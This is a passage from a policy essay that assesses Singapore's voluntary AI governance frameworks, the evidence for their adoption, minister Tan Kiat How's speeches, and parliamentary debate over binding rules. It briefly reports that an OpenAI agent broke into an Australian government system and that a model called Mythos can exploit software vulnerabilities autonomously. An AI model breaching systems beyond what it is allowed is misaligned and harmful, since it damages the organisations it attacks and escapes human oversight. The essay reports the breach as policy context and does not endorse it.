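IMDA's *Singapore and World Economic Forum driving AI Adoption and Innovation* (2020) announced that fifteen global companies had "taken up" the framework. A footnote refers more loosely to "takeup and alignment" by over fifteen organisations, and names DBS, HSBC, Mastercard, Visa, Suade Labs, pymetrics, UCARE.AI and Ngee Ann Polytechnic. IMDA did not explain how it counted. IMDA's *List of organizations featured in the Model Framework* and the Compendium each name eight organisations. MSD is in both, so the total is fifteen. The adoption figure may therefore be little more than a count of the published examples.

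According to Computer Weekly, Iswaran argued at Davos that adoption by international organisations showed the framework's practical value. Three years later, the government was still citing much the same organisations. The Leader of the Opposition's *Regulatory Framework for Artificial Intelligence Governance in Singapore* (2023) reproduces a parliamentary answer in which Janil Puthucheary listed DBS, HSBC, Visa and Microsoft as adopters but did not describe what any of them had changed.

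IMDA said that more than 60 organisations, including Google, Microsoft and KPMG, contributed to ISAGO. Contributing to the guide does not show that a company follows it. Yeong, in *Regulators' Perspectives on AI, Technology and Personal Data Protection*, applied the figure to Singapore's AI guidance in general, which makes it easier to mistake for a count of users.

Most of the praise came from organisations that had taken part in the work. In endorsements that IMDA published, a Mastercard executive noted that the company had worked on the framework with the PDPC, then called it "a valuable reference point in developing our own practices". His remark is some evidence of influence, but he did not name a practice that had changed. The World Economic Forum, whose head of AI called the framework "an essential tool", was co-author of its companion guide.

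In April 2019, Singapore won an award at the World Summit on the Information Society Forum, a UN-level event, for the framework, the Advisory Council and the university research programme, according to Remolina and Seah, who worked at the centre running that programme. The award is no evidence that the framework had any effect, because the framework was less than three months old and still open for comment. IMDA's *Background on Singapore's AI approach* (2019), an annex to the award announcement, describes the initiatives but not how the judges assessed them.

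Better evidence comes from organisations that applied the guidance to actual work. *From principles to practice* describes a 2019 pilot that Deutsche Bank, the law firm Linklaters, Microsoft, Standard Chartered and Visa ran at the regulators' invitation. They tested the framework, together with guidance from Singapore's financial regulator, on three AI uses, one of which predicts which payment cards customers will use for travel. PDPC's *Volume 2 Compendium of Use Cases* reports that AI Singapore, the national AI programme, drew on the framework and ISAGO for a checklist that its project teams use. In both cases the documents reached people who were building or assessing AI systems, though AI Singapore is itself a government programme.

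None of these accounts measures whether companies treated customers better as a result, or cites an independent study of the question. Such a study would have to compare outcomes such as wrongful refusals and successful appeals, either at the same companies before and after they adopted the framework or between adopters and similar companies that did not adopt it. Because the framework requires no reports to the PDPC, much of the data would have to come from the companies.

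## Tan's later statements and the case for and against voluntary rules

Tan has spoken often about AI since he entered politics, but he has made no known public statement looking back on the work of 2018 to 2020. He gave at least four speeches on AI in 2025 and did not name the 2019 framework in any of them. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, looked back on the framework in *Opening Keynote by Minister Josephine Teo at Asia Tech x Artificial Intelligence* (Teo, 2024). She said Singapore wrote the framework before its first national AI strategy because it considered governance as important as innovation, but she did not mention Tan.

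Tan works under Teo at the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), the successor to MCI. The Prime Minister's Office announced an additional post for him at the health ministry in *Changes to Cabinet and Other Appointments (May 2025)* (2025), and he was still answering for MDDI in Parliament in October 2026.

### The frameworks that followed

IMDA released AI Verify in 2022, two years after Tan left the agency. It is a testing framework and software toolkit that companies can use to check their AI systems for problems such as bias. One early user, the start-up XOPA.ai, uses it to check the fairness of its recruitment software. In May 2024, the government announced that it would extend the Model Framework to generative AI, and Teo launched Project Moonshot, a toolkit for testing that technology.

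The newest framework covers agentic AI, systems that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves, such as making purchases. Digital Policy Alert's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI (Version 1.0)* (2026) dates the framework's release to 22 January 2026. *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at ATxSummit 2026* (Teo, 2026) announced an update in May with case studies from companies such as PwC and Workday.

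According to a parliamentary reply of 6 May (MDDI, 2026), the agentic framework advises companies not to let an agent take high-stakes or irreversible actions without human review. It also advises them to tell users at the outset that they are dealing with an agent, what it can do and which data it can access. The advice on human review is still voluntary, but it is firmer than in the 2019 and 2020 editions, which never assigned a level of human involvement to cases of severe harm.

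### Tan's speeches in 2025

In *Opening Keynote by SMS Tan Kiat How at ATxSummit Day 2*, delivered on 29 May 2025, Tan (2025) presented a Testing Starter Kit for generative AI, which he called "a set of voluntary guidelines". He said companies could act "on their own terms and at their own pace", and that the kit would let them "take the lead" in building systems that people trust. The kit drew on a pilot in which more than 30 companies worked with specialist testers. Having someone outside the company examine the system was an advance on the 2020 self-assessment guide, although companies still chose whether to take part.

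In October, Tan said in *Opening Address by SMS Tan Kiat How at Tech Week Singapore 2025* (2025) that Singapore was "prepared to make legislation when needed", once the government was clear that there were risks to manage. He spoke of "humility", since the government would not know all the answers about a fast-moving industry. He also argued that sensible regulation was in the industry's interest.

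Three weeks later, he told the American Chamber of Commerce that "only with proper guard rails in place can proper innovation happen" (*Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How at AmChamSG Balestier Series*, 2025). In 2018, he had warned that strict data protection laws may stifle innovation. The two statements are compatible, because Tan uses "guard rails" for guidelines and tests as well as laws. But he was now presenting safeguards as a condition of innovation rather than mainly as a possible obstacle to it.

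Tan used the same image in November, in *Opening Address by SMS Tan Kiat How At EuroCham AI Summit 2025* (2025). He compared AI development to travelling down a mountain path with a sharp turn ahead, and said the guard rails had to be there in case something went wrong. The comparison favours acting before an accident, but his examples, the AI Verify Foundation and a testing programme, were both voluntary.

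That speech also weakens his 2018 argument that businesses' inexperience with AI was a reason to hold back. He told European companies that they had gone beyond "early days of AI experimentation", and that adoption among the firms his ministry surveyed had risen from about five in ten to seven in ten within a year. He still thought the technology itself was at a "very early, nascent" stage, as he had told the Americans in October. This leaves the speed of technical change as his main reason for caution about fixed rules.

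### Powerful models and agents in 2026

In 2026, Tan turned from companies' ordinary use of AI to what the most capable models can do. On 5 May, he answered MPs' questions about Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit software vulnerabilities by itself. MDDI (2026) published the oral reply, which a later MDDI reply (2026) attributes to Tan. He described Mythos as part of a continuum and AI-enabled cyber risk as "an amplification of an existing systemic risk". The government had no access to Mythos, so it relied on published evaluations, threat intelligence and contacts with AI companies.

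Tan also said it was "a matter of time" before fully autonomous agents ran entire attack campaigns. The following month, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government system.

Parts of Singapore's approach were already binding. Tan told Parliament that the Cyber Security Agency can direct and enforce action under the Cybersecurity Act where necessary. The agency was reviewing what owners of critical information infrastructure must do, because AI has shortened the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and an attack. Tan therefore defends both voluntary guidance for AI in general and enforceable duties for the systems the country depends on.

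Tan went furthest beyond the 2019 framework on 24 September, at a forum on ties between Singapore and China. Lee (2026) reported in *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* that Tan thought countries could agree on a few practical matters without regulating AI in the same way. They would first need credible ways to evaluate what a model can do, especially if it could assist cyberattacks or biological research. When a model crossed an important capability threshold, additional safeguards would apply. These might limit the tools the model can use, record its actions, or let an operator intervene. Countries would also share information about serious failures.

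A capability threshold applies to the model itself, whoever uses it, so it can cover the victims of misuse whom the 2019 framework's harm matrix leaves out. Lee reports no proposal from Tan about who would set the thresholds or whether they would bind developers. However, Singapore had joined more than 20 countries in backing a call to control the most advanced models.

Tan's commercial reasoning has changed less and is still close to his 2018 argument about consumers' trust. He said that when an agent buys something for a customer, people need to know who authorised the purchase, whether anyone can trace it and who is responsible if it goes wrong. He described such questions as "becoming requirements for commerce".

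The Australian breach brought the subject back to Parliament. On 7 October, Tan said that the risks of agentic AI were "extensions of existing challenges" and that the government was reviewing how to strengthen its frameworks, according to AsiaOne's *'Cannot wait for others to tell us'* (2026). MDDI (2025) had used almost the same sentences in a written reply to the MP Andre Low on 14 October 2025, so they are weak evidence of Tan's own thinking. They also show that the review had been going on since at least then, although the ministry had released the agentic framework in the meantime.

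Tan Kiat How did acknowledge that agents create new dimensions of risk (Elysia Tan, 2026, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; safeguards under review*). Teo had been less certain than her ministry's stock phrase suggests, saying in July that the errors and safety issues from agents were "honestly not completely well understood" (Young, 2026, *Risks of autonomous AI agents not yet fully understood*). If she is right, the government cannot yet know how well rules written for older systems will suit agents.

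MP Alex Yam asked whether AI developers must promptly notify the authorities of incidents. OpenAI had discovered the Australian breach in August and alerted the authorities there weeks later. According to AsiaOne, Tan did not answer yes or no, but said that Singapore "certainly welcomes" companies that take responsibility. He also pointed out that malicious actors can adapt public models, so Singapore "cannot just wait for other people to tell us that they are hacking us".

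Tan was right that attackers will not report themselves, but Yam had asked about developers that discover a breach by their own systems. He said the government would keep reviewing its existing rules on incident reporting. Thirteen days earlier, Tan had urged countries to find common ground on the subject.

### The government's case for voluntary guidance

Teo gave the fullest explanation of why Singapore has no general AI law. Existing laws cover many of the harms. The government can order a correction to false news whether a person or a machine wrote it, and Parliament updated the Penal Code so that threatening to distribute intimate images is a crime even when the images are fake. A practical advantage of this approach is that a victim does not have to prove that the system involved counts as AI.

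The government has also passed narrower laws when it found a gap. In a July 2026 reply, the ministry cited a law against manipulated content depicting election candidates (MDDI, 2026). The same reply shows a limit of the argument, since its example for hiring was the "upcoming" Workplace Fairness Act, which job applicants could not yet rely on.

Another reason to keep the rules voluntary is that nobody has settled how to test AI systems. On 25 February 2026, after Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked the chatbot Grok, the MP Cai Yinzhou asked whether IMDA would require content filters and digital watermarks for high-risk AI tools. MDDI (2026) replied that testing standards and technical solutions were "still developing" and that it would update its policies as they matured. The pilot that Tan described in May 2025 supports this caution, because it found that the relevant risks depend on how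 a system is used, that suitable test data rarely exists in advance, and that a fault may lie in a part of the system that the output does not reveal. A legal requirement to pass poor tests could give customers false confidence.

The government also argues that rules should follow evidence. When companies first sold cars to the public, Teo said, nobody understood all the risks or which measures would reduce them. The Model Framework's history gives this argument some support. If Parliament had turned the first edition into law in 2019, that law would fit today's chatbots and agents badly. Because the guidance was voluntary, officials could extend it without waiting for new legislation. According to MDDI, sector guidelines that are not compulsory "at the outset" also give regulators useful feedback for later policy.

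### MPs' questions about binding rules

Since 2025, several MPs have asked what would lead the government to move from guidance to law. Low asked for a "specific plan" to regulate agentic AI, including new legal powers. MDDI pointed to existing laws, the Model Framework, and trials of agents within government.

In May 2026, Sylvia Lim asked which "triggers" would turn the agentic framework into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. MDDI did not name any. It said that uses and safeguards were still evolving and that it would monitor them with sector regulators.

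Alex Yeo received the most specific answer, in July. He asked what risk factors or thresholds would justify regulation, and whether the ministry would require human oversight of fully automated decisions that materially affect people, such as job decisions. MDDI said the need for regulation depends on how a technology is deployed, what harm it may cause and whether existing measures work. These considerations are sensible, but they include no thresholds, so a company still would not know how much harm would lead the government to act. The ministry did not commit either way on human oversight.

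The ministry's later answers added little. In August, Cai asked what standard of care applies to companies that deploy agents and whether requirements would become mandatory for high-consequence uses. MDDI (2026) repeated its guidance on accountability and referred him to the July reply. In September, Cassandra Lee asked about compulsory disclosures for sensitive uses of AI, such as those involving health care or children. MDDI (2026) described its new transparency guidelines for chatbots as a "voluntary baseline" and again cited the July factors.

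Teo has hinted at stronger rules. In September 2026, she said that AI may eventually need a safety regime like civil aviation's (Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*). The comparison matters because airlines cannot opt out of aviation safety rules. The following month, CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reported that work on tougher measures was under way. Neither statement set a date for new rules.

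The subject came up again on 4 November, when the MP Tin Pei Ling proposed a registry that others could use to verify an agent's identity and what it has permission to do. She argued that agents' autonomy "demands new ways of governance", according to CNA's *Adjournment motion on national digital identity infrastructure for AI agents* (2026). Jasmin Lau, also a senior minister of state at MDDI, replied for the government. AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?'* (2026) reports that Lau supported Tin's aims and would assess whether Singapore might eventually need a national registry. IMDA was already exploring with Google, Cloudflare and others whether the internet's domain name system could identify agents.

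Lau also said that GovTech, the government's technology agency, was building an internal registry of public agencies' AI agents and the officers responsible for them. The government evidently considers such records useful for its own agents, which makes it harder to argue that it is too early to ask companies to keep them for high-risk agents.

### The case against relying on voluntary rules

The most obvious weakness is that no one enforces the guidance. In February, Cai had also asked how the ministry would audit AI models for compliance with the Model Framework, and MDDI did not describe any audits. The guidance therefore gives the people affected no right they can use. For example, a traveller whose insurance claim an AI system wrongly refuses cannot use it to demand a human review. Existing law may help, but the traveller may never learn that AI was involved, because telling customers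 is also voluntary.

The argument from evidence is also partly circular. The government wants to learn from experience before it makes rules, but the framework does not require companies to report what goes wrong. The government therefore learns mainly from companies that volunteer, which are likely to be the more careful ones, and from failures too large to hide.

Immature testing is a good reason not to set a legal pass mark, but a much weaker reason not to require companies to report serious incidents or tell customers that AI made a decision, since neither duty depends on a reliable test. These duties would burden companies, especially small ones, but the government could limit them to high-risk uses. A law also would not have to fix every technical detail. The cybersecurity regime that Tan described to Parliament already combines legal powers with standards that the agency can revise.

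By contrast, Malaysia's digital minister told parliament on 8 October 2025, the day of Tan's Tech Week speech, that his country was preparing a risk-based AI law. The law would define AI harms and require incident reporting, according to *Malaysia preparing risk-based AI law to address rising harms, minister says* (Abu Bakar, 2025). If it takes effect, Singapore will be able to compare its results with Malaysia's.

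Critics can also question why Singapore chose light rules, since they suit a country that depends on foreign capital and technology. Tan told the American Chamber of Commerce that Singapore had embraced technology and the world because it was "the only viable path", and invited the chamber's members to set up AI centres in Singapore. A month later, he promoted a programme of up to S$150 million that gives companies cloud credits, AI tools and consultancy through Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. The government is paying to spread the products of companies it might have to regulate, two of which had seats on the Advisory Council.

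This shows a conflict of interest but does not prove that investment decided the policy. Singapore has passed binding laws on online falsehoods and harmful content, which also affect large foreign technology companies. Tan's model for the AI industry is Singapore's financial centre, which he said grew because firms from around the world could operate there with confidence. Banks there work under binding rules and a regulator that can punish them, so his comparison also supports firmer regulation of AI.
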